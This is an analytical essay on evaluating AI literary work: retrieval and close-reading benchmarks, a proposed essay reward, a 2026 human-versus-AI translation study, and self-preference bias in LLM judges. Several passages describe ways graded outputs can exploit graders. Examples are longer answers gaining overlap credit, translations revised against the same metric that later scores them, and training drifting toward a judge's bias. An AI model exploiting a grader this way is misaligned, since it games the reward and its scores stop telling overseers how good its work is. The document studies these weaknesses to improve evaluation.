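A marking scheme can also be interpreted in conflicting ways. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam essay that three human examiners marked 1, 7 and 8. The essay reached the right answers but didn't name the section of the law it relied on, and the marking rules didn't specify whether that omission put it in a lower band or only lowered its mark within a band. Three LLM judges all took a third view and gave marks in between, closer to the higher two. Their agreement doesn't show that their interpretation of the rules was right.

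### Benchmarks that need a right answer

AI benchmarks for literature usually replace the essay with a task that a program can score. *RELiC* (Thai, Chang and colleagues, 2022) contains 78,574 excerpts of criticism that quote one of 79 books, including *The Turn of the Screw*. A model gets each excerpt without its quotation and has to find the quotation among all the passages of the same length in the book, about 4,900 on average. The paper's best model ranked the right quotation first 9.4% of the time and in the top hundred 61% of the time.

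For comparison with the model, experts in English literature took a simpler test on *Pride and Prejudice*, with only three quotations to choose from. At least two of three experts picked the right one in 93.5% of cases, while the best model was right in 67.5%. A word-matching program had supplied the two wrong quotations, so they often shared words with the criticism without supporting its point. All three experts chose the same quotation only 68.5% of the time.

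This kind of test can handle rival interpretations because the model doesn't have to decide who is right. It gets credit for finding Mrs Grose's words at the lake when the critic agrees with Wilson, and for finding her recognition of Quint when the critic believes in the ghosts. But the critic has already done the interpreting, and only the quotation that the critic used counts as correct. One critic wrote that Elizabeth Bennet's discomfiture after reading Darcy's letter has "a Greek ring", and quoted "Till this moment I never knew myself". All three experts preferred a line the model had ranked second, in which "her anger was turned against herself".

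Later models did much better on a harder version of the task. In *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models*, Thai and Iyyer (2025) gave models a whole novel and asked them to write out the quotation missing from a piece of criticism. They used 292 examples from seven books, after one of the two researchers had checked that a reader could identify each quotation from the book and the criticism. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 64.7% right, and DeepSeek-R1, the best open-weight model, got 29.1%. On 40 of the examples, Gemini scored 62.5% and a human expert 55.0%, a difference of only three examples. The expert had also selected the examples.

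Gemini's answers were on average three times as long as the original quotations, and the expert's were about twice as long. The scoring program checked for overlap with the right quotation, so longer answers probably had a better chance of including it.

The answer key caused problems here too. One passage of criticism discusses the trial of Justine in *Frankenstein*. Gemini and the expert both chose the sentence about the public's reaction to Elizabeth's plea for Justine, which fits the surrounding discussion well. Both answers were marked wrong because the critic had quoted Victor Frankenstein on his own gloomy imagination. Thai and Iyyer accept that several passages can plausibly support the same claim.

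*KRISTEVA* (Sui, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) tests close reading, the detailed analysis of how a text's language creates meaning. The researchers started with 49 student essays from one introductory literature course at the University of Texas at Austin and dropped those graded below 80%. GPT-4o extracted the students' points about style and historical context, and another model wrote less convincing alternatives. This produced 1,331 multiple-choice questions of 11 types.

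| | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.5 |
| Weakest model | 49.7 |
| Best model (Phi-4) | 69.7 |
| Weakest of three PhD students | 61.5 |
| Weighted average of the PhD students | 65.6 |
| Best of the PhD students | 74.7 |

Sui and colleagues emphasize that the best human score beat the best model on 10 of the 11 question types. But that comparison uses the highest of three human scores for each type, and the students answered only a small part of the benchmark. The students' weighted average beat the best model on three types and tied on one. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about today's models.

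On a chance-corrected measure, two PhD students in classics agreed at 0.64, while a classicist and a PhD student in English agreed at 0.52. On questions about which feature of a passage mattered most, the English student matched the answer key 75% of the time and the classicists never did. Each student answered only a few such questions, so the difference may be due to chance, but Fish would have expected it from readers trained in different departments.

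Sui and colleagues recognize that several interpretations can be right at once, so they had the course instructor check that three less reasonable alternatives could be written for each correct answer. This makes the questions fairer, but two equally good rival readings should then never appear together. If a question asked why James has the governess describe Quint so precisely, the options could include Wilson's reading or the one in which the ghosts are real, but not both. The benchmark also leaves out the stage where students build their own argument, because the course's exams did not allow time for it. A model could therefore do well on *KRISTEVA* and still be unable to defend either view of the governess.

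### A reward that ignores which side an essay takes

One could apply the AP exam's principle to training by rewarding textual support and coherence, penalizing misquotation, and ignoring the conclusion. A simple version of the reward is

$$r = q\,s\,c,$$

where *q* is 1 if every quotation is accurate and 0 if not, *s* is how well the evidence supports the reading, and *c* is how well the argument fits together, both from 0 to 1. Multiplying the scores prevents a polished argument from making up for a lack of evidence. The table applies the formula to four invented essays, with scores for *s* and *c* chosen for illustration.

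| Essay | *q* | *s* | *c* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ghosts are real, because Mrs Grose recognizes Quint from the description. Only some people can see them, which explains the scene at the lake. | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| She imagines them, because Mrs Grose sees nobody at the lake. She could have heard about Quint before she described him. | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The ghosts are real, because the governess reports seeing them again and again. | 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
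| She imagines them, because Mrs Grose calls her mad in a letter. | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |

The two good essays receive equal rewards, and the fourth is rejected because its letter doesn't exist. In the story, Mrs Grose can't read. A program can do much of the quotation checking, since Thai and Iyyer used approximate matching to confirm that a model's answer came from the novel.

The third essay is harder to grade automatically, because its quotations are accurate and it has plenty of them. They don't help because the governess would report the same sightings if she were imagining them. If *G* means that the ghosts are real, *I* that she imagines them, and *E* is a passage in the story, then

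$$\frac{P(G\mid E)}{P(I\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid G)}{P(E\mid I)}\times\frac{P(G)}{P(I)}.$$

The ghosts in Henry James's *The Turn of the Screw* can be read as real or as the governess's hallucinations. A passage supports one reading over the other only if James would have been more likely to include it under that reading. The governess's reported sightings are about equally likely under both, so they don't change the odds. If Mrs. Grose's recognition of Quint triples the odds that the ghosts are real and the scene at the lake cuts those odds to a third, the two passages cancel out. A grader should therefore check whether an essay explains the best evidence for the opposing reading, rather than count its quotations.

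Checking that quotations are accurate also wouldn't catch selective quotation. In *The Turn of the Screw*, Mrs Grose says at the lake that she sees no one there, but the next day, after hearing Flora use shocking language, she tells the governess, "I believe." An essay could accurately quote the first scene and leave out the second. The rubric could list passages that every essay on the question must address, but whoever writes the list could favour one interpretation.

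The grader may also favor one reading regardless of how well it is argued. A developer could test for this by having the same writers argue both sides and comparing the average scores. If essays arguing that the ghosts are real average 0.80 and essays arguing that they aren't average 0.78, training could eventually eliminate the second reading, as it did with "You tired?" The gap isn't necessarily a bias, because the story may support the first reading slightly better. Hirsch would object to giving the two good essays equal rewards at all, since he thought that rival readings can be equally coherent even when only one is correct. His objection is a good one if the prompt is about what James meant.

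Rewarding support and coherence could also admit too many interpretations. Some critics have cast Mrs Grose as the villain of The Turn of the Screw, and a clever essay could support that view with accurate quotations and explain away the contrary evidence. Checking the quotations wouldn't establish whether the reading is valid, but a panel of critics could decide.

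## Whether graders recognise the best writing

A panel of critics can decide which readings or translations are valid without deciding which is best. A grader might accept every good translation of a novel and still give the flattest one the highest score. A model trained on that grader would learn to write flat translations, and counting mistakes would not reveal the problem. So it matters whether automatic graders agree with people who read a great deal, especially about the best work.

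### Fifteen novels in two translations

*AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026) compared published English translations of 15 recent novels, five each from French, Polish and Japanese, with new AI translations. GPT-5.4 translated each novel's opening in pieces. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 then reviewed the pieces for accuracy, voice and style, sent weak ones back for revision and checked the finished draft for consistency.

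The 15 readers said they read between 12 and 120 books a year. Each was given two of the novels, and every novel had two readers. They read about 8,000 words (some 30 pages) of one translation and then the same pages of the other, without knowing which was human and which was AI. For each novel, one reader began with the human version and the other with the AI version. After a day's break, they compared the two translations side by side in passages of about 300 words and highlighted good and poor wording.

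| | Human translation | AI translation |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred after reading the whole excerpt (30 comparisons) | 19 | 11 |
| Preferred passage by passage (772 comparisons) | 522 | 250 |
| Strongly preferred passage by passage | 205 | 54 |
| Words highlighted as good, per 1,000 | 108 | 69 |
| Words highlighted as poor, per 1,000 | 43 | 101 |
| Readings after which the reader was keen to continue | 66% | 54% |

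The preference for the human version was statistically significant for passages but not for whole excerpts. The human version won a similar share of comparisons in both tests, 63% in one and 68% in the other. The main difference is that there were many more passages. They still came from only 15 readers and 15 books, so the result is imprecise. Ferstler and colleagues estimate the odds of choosing the human version at 3.3 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 7.6.

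After reading both versions, readers correctly identified the AI translation in 17 of 30 cases, little better than guessing. But in 28 of the 30 they believed the version they preferred was human, including all 11 cases in which they preferred the AI translation. They may have reasoned that the better version had to be human, or they may have liked a version less because they suspected it was AI. Readers compared passages after making these guesses, so the guesses could have influenced those comparisons too.

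The two readers of each novel chose the same version of the whole excerpt for only 6 of the 15 books. Choosing at random would produce 7.5 matches on average, but 15 books are too few to conclude much from the difference. The readers agreed on 63.7% of individual passages, and on 79.5% of those where both thought one version was significantly better. They seem to notice many of the same strengths and weaknesses but differ over how much a clumsy passage should count against the whole excerpt. In 13 of the 15 books, the amount of poor wording varied more from passage to passage in the AI translation than in the human one.

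Readers sometimes preferred the AI translation to the human one. They chose the AI version in 88% of the passages from *Hooked*, by Asako Yuzuki, and both of the book's readers favoured it overall. At the other extreme, readers chose the AI version in only 4% of one book's passages. The AI also won some passages through small word choices, such as "bento containers" where the published version had "plastic containers".

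English is probably the easiest target language for AI. In a follow-up, five native speakers read translations of two of the novels into Spanish, French, Polish or Japanese, and preferred the human version in 103 of 111 passages. In one passage, the Polish translator wrote *nekrolog* (obituary), while the AI wrote a phrase meaning "posthumous press articles". Four of the five readers identified the AI version, and some of them were researchers or volunteers, so this comparison was less blind than the main one.

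### What the graders scored higher

Ferstler and colleagues scored the same passages with two QE metrics, CometKiwi and MetricX-24, and with LiTransProQA, a 2025 method in which a language model answers questions about a literary translation. All three gave the AI versions better average scores. The last column shows Kendall's τ, which measures correlation with the readers' choices on a scale from −1 to 1.

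| Grader | Human translation | AI translation | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiTransProQA (higher is better) | 0.920 | 0.996 | −0.12 |
| CometKiwi, averaged over paragraphs (higher is better) | 0.722 | 0.760 | −0.32 |
| MetricX-24, whole passages (lower is better) | 8.66 | 8.35 | −0.08 |
| MetricX-24, averaged over paragraphs (lower is better) | 5.67 | 5.18 | −0.22 |

The gaps are too consistent to be chance, but they differ a lot in what they mean. MetricX's scores for the two versions of a passage differed by 0.31 points on a 25-point scale, which is less than a third of the penalty for one minor error. That is better described as almost no difference than as a strong preference for the AI translations. It is still a failure, because readers highlighted more than twice as much poor wording in the AI translations.

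LiTransProQA's near-perfect score for the AI is weak evidence, because the AI versions had been revised with its help. During translation, GPT-5.4 answered 25 questions from a modified version of LiTransProQA about each piece. Any piece that got a "no" or more than five "maybes" went back for revision, up to a limit. Pombal and colleagues warned about this kind of metric interference. A different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered the questions in the final test, but the questions were much the same. The human translators had no chance to revise their work against these questions.

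CometKiwi played no part in making the translations, so its preference needs another explanation. It may be partly due to errors in matching the translations to the source. A program matched them paragraph by paragraph using a rough machine translation, which is harder when a human translator has moved or merged sentences. Ferstler and colleagues filtered out suspicious matches but may have missed some. MetricX's gap was smaller on whole passages, where people had checked every match, than on paragraphs, which fits this explanation, although the text length also differed.

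The negative correlations also need care. Suppose τ simply compares which version the grader scored higher with which version the reader chose. A grader that always picked the AI would then agree 250 times and disagree 522 times, for a τ of

$$\frac{250-522}{772}=-0.35.$$

CometKiwi's −0.32 would then mean little more than that it nearly always scored the AI version higher. If τ instead compares the size of the gap from one passage to the next, a constant bias towards the AI version would have no effect, and −0.32 would mean something much worse, that CometKiwi scored the AI version most favourably where readers liked it least. Ferstler and colleagues attribute the negative values to readers usually preferring the human version while metrics score the AI version higher, which suggests the first interpretation.

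If a grader gave every AI translation the same bonus, the bonus would cancel out in training. The bias does harm when the grader also gives a higher score to the more machine-like of two AI translations, or lowers a model's scores as it starts to write more like a good translator. This study had only one AI version of each passage, so it couldn't test for that.

A grader that always chose the human version would match readers on 68% of the passage comparisons, while a second reader matched the first on only 64%. So a simple detector of AI text could score higher than a human judge here without measuring how well the passages are written. The passages where both readers preferred the AI version are a better test.

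In the metrics' defence, they compare a translation with its source, while the readers saw only the English. A translator who cuts an awkward clause may please readers and still deserve a lower score for accuracy. Since nobody checked the accuracy of the published translations in this study, some of the disagreement may come from the metrics and readers judging different things. A publisher cares about both accuracy and how well the English reads, but a reward made only from QE would leave out the second.

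### Earlier tests of literary graders

Graders have looked better in other studies of literary translation. Ran Zhang, Wei Zhao and Steffen Eger reported in 2024 that automatic metrics correlated moderately with human ratings but were poor at ranking professional translations above machine translations. Zhang and colleagues then developed LiTransProQA with advice from professional literary translators, and it outperformed the metrics they compared it with. Ferstler and colleagues consider their findings consistent with both papers.

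The results are compatible because a correlation over many translations mostly measures whether a grader can separate competent machine translations from bad ones. A grader can get a respectable correlation that way and still misrank the human version. The AI translations of 2026 are also better than the ones in those studies, so a grader has fewer obvious mistakes to find. LiTransProQA's earlier tests also used short passages that nobody had revised against its questions.

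Some tests use only machine translations. For example, *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?* (2025) measures how often a metric agrees with experts' preference between two machine translations of a literary paragraph. Such tests are closer to training, where all the candidates are machine-generated, but a grader that does well on them may still be unable to recognize a translation better than any machine's.

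Developers who lack human readers sometimes check graders against each other. *Better Literary Translation* (2026) trains models to translate literature and relies on LLM judges because qualified bilingual readers are scarce and expensive. It checked the judges by having four of them rank six models, and they agreed on 88.9% of the comparisons. The paper takes this as confirmation that the judges are detecting real differences in quality. That may be right, since almost any grader should score a good translation model above a poor one. But Ferstler and colleagues' three graders also agreed with each other about which translations were better on average, and the readers disagreed with all three.

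### Judges of original prose

Original fiction has no source text, so faithfulness to a source can't explain why a grader prefers AI stories. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people and an LLM judge rated stories by humans and by AI on 11 aspects of creativity. The people rated the two groups of stories similarly, with significant differences only in authenticity and elaboration, both favouring the AI. The LLM judge favoured the AI stories much more strongly.

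On some of the 11 aspects, the judge gave every AI story the same score, regardless of which model wrote it. This is a more serious problem for training than the bias, because if all of a model's stories get the same score, the reward contains no information about which one to reinforce.

Human readers don't agree on AI writing either. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) collected earlier studies whose results conflicted, partly because they used different kinds of judges. Average readers had rated AI poems above those of celebrated poets, while literary experts had preferred professional writers to AI.

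In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked 28 writers from creative-writing master's programmes and three language models to imitate 50 acclaimed authors. Then 28 expert judges and 131 lay judges compared the results without knowing who had written them. When the models worked only from instructions and examples in a prompt, the experts preferred the human version 82.7% of the time. When the models had been trained further on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI version 62% of the time. The lay judges preferred the AI version in both conditions.

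The experts therefore had no fixed objection to AI writing. A companion paper by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, suggests they had disliked the features that mark a text as machine-written. AI detectors flagged 97% of the prompted texts but only 3% of the retrained models' texts. The experts' dislike disappeared along with those features, though the retrained models had also learned a great deal about each author, which may have mattered more. General readers favoured the retrained models by a wider margin than the experts did.

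These excerpts were no longer than 450 words, and the task was to imitate a known author. The test therefore partly measured likeness to a reference, and a model trained on all of an author's books is well suited to that. The result doesn't show that readers would prefer an AI's novel, or its work in a style nobody has used before.

The prompted condition produced texts that lay readers liked but experts mostly didn't. A developer who trained a reward model on lay readers' choices would therefore keep the style that experts reject, and using the usual LLM judge would probably have the same result.

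### Whether models favour their own work

A language model may favour AI stories because they resemble what it would have written. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which Claude Fable 5.1 produced a chart crammed with information, where a human designer had made a clean and simple one. If a model's standards favour fuller charts, it would both produce the crowded chart and prefer it to the simple one, no matter who had made them.

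Models don't always favour their own outputs. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) measured 20 models and found that eight favoured their own outputs, nine marked them down and three showed no measurable bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked its own outputs down the most. Bias in either direction was most widespread in text generation, where 10 models showed it.

Some of the measured self-preference also comes from judges that don't know the answer. A model that gets a hard question wrong may well choose its own answer over a correct one, but it might equally choose the same wrong answer from another model. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects for this by checking how each judge chooses when none of the answers is its own. Across reproductions of four well-known studies, such uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference.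 This correction needs questions with known answers, so it can't be applied directly to stories.

There is less evidence on fiction. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models with different trained characters score the same stories. The judge's character changed the scores, but judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly.

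Self-preference in the strict sense also can't explain the result for novels, because Gemini graded translations by GPT-5.4 and Claude, and CometKiwi and MetricX don't generate text. If the graders share a bias, it is towards machine writing in general.

### Four explanations for the gap

Differences in readers' tastes limit how well any grader can do, but they poorly explain why graders consistently favour AI writing. If the choices were mostly a matter of personal taste, graders should be right about half the time, not wrong in one direction. Ferstler and colleagues also found the same correlations when they kept only the passages on which both readers agreed, so two people had seen whatever the graders missed in those passages.

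Short passages can't fully explain this either, because readers preferred the human version when they compared 300-word passages. However, they had already read all 30 pages twice, so they knew the characters and the narrator's voice. One reader complained that the AI version made it hard to tell who was speaking. A metric that scores each paragraph separately is less likely to detect that problem, and averaging the scores also hides how much a translation's quality varies.

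The graders' training on errors explains more. A metric trained on error counts isn't taught to score a brilliant sentence above a correct one. But this alone predicts a tie between two good translations, and readers had also found many more faults in the AI version. They complained most about sentence structure. In Wiesław Myśliwski's *Needle's Eye*, for example, the AI wrote "his legs refuse obedience and his eyes no longer come together in seeing". In Bill Johnston's published translation, the legs "won't do what they're told to" and the eyes can't see clearly. The AI's sentence probably stays close to the Polish, so an annotator looking for mistranslations might let it pass or mark it as a minor style error, but a reader who meets such a sentence on every page is likely to stop reading.

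Familiarity best explains why the graders favour machine output. Metrics learn mostly from ratings of machine translations, so when a human translator recasts a sentence, the result is unlike most of the metrics' training data. LLM judges may similarly favour text that is predictable to them, which would also fit their high ratings of AI stories. But *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that familiarity does not always account for the bias. It compared only outputs that were highly predictable to a judge and calculated how strongly the judge still favoured its own, with 1 meaning no preference. The result was 1.03 for health advice, so familiarity could account for nearly all of the bias there, but 1.48 for programming. Nobody has run this test on prose.

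One experiment could distinguish between most of these explanations. It would use four versions of each passage: the published translation, the AI version, and two new ones. For the third version, a literary translator would fix only the wording in the AI version that readers had highlighted as poor. For the fourth, a language model would paraphrase the published translation without changing its meaning, and bilingual checkers would confirm that it had added no errors.

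If graders favour machine style, the paraphrase should score higher than the published translation, even if readers like it less. If graders miss the faults that bother readers, the repaired AI version should score no higher than the unrepaired one. If they detect faults but not merits, the repaired version should score the same as the published translation, even though readers still prefer the published translation. Scoring everything again with the previous pages included would show how much worse the graders judge passages in isolation.

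The bilingual checkers should also rate the accuracy of all four versions. If the published translations are less faithful exactly where CometKiwi scores them lower, then the metric is measuring accuracy properly and developers need a second score for the prose. The experiment would need at least ten readers per book instead of two, because when only two readers disagree, it is impossible to tell whether the passage divides readers in general or one of the two is unusual.

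An easier test would use existing data. Ferstler and colleagues have released about 7,200 highlighted phrases along with the readers' choices. Developers could retrain a metric on most of the books and test it on the others. If it then predicted readers' choices for those other books, its earlier failure to do so would be largely due to its old training data. The test books would have to include *Hooked*, because otherwise the metric could pass just by learning to detect AI writing.
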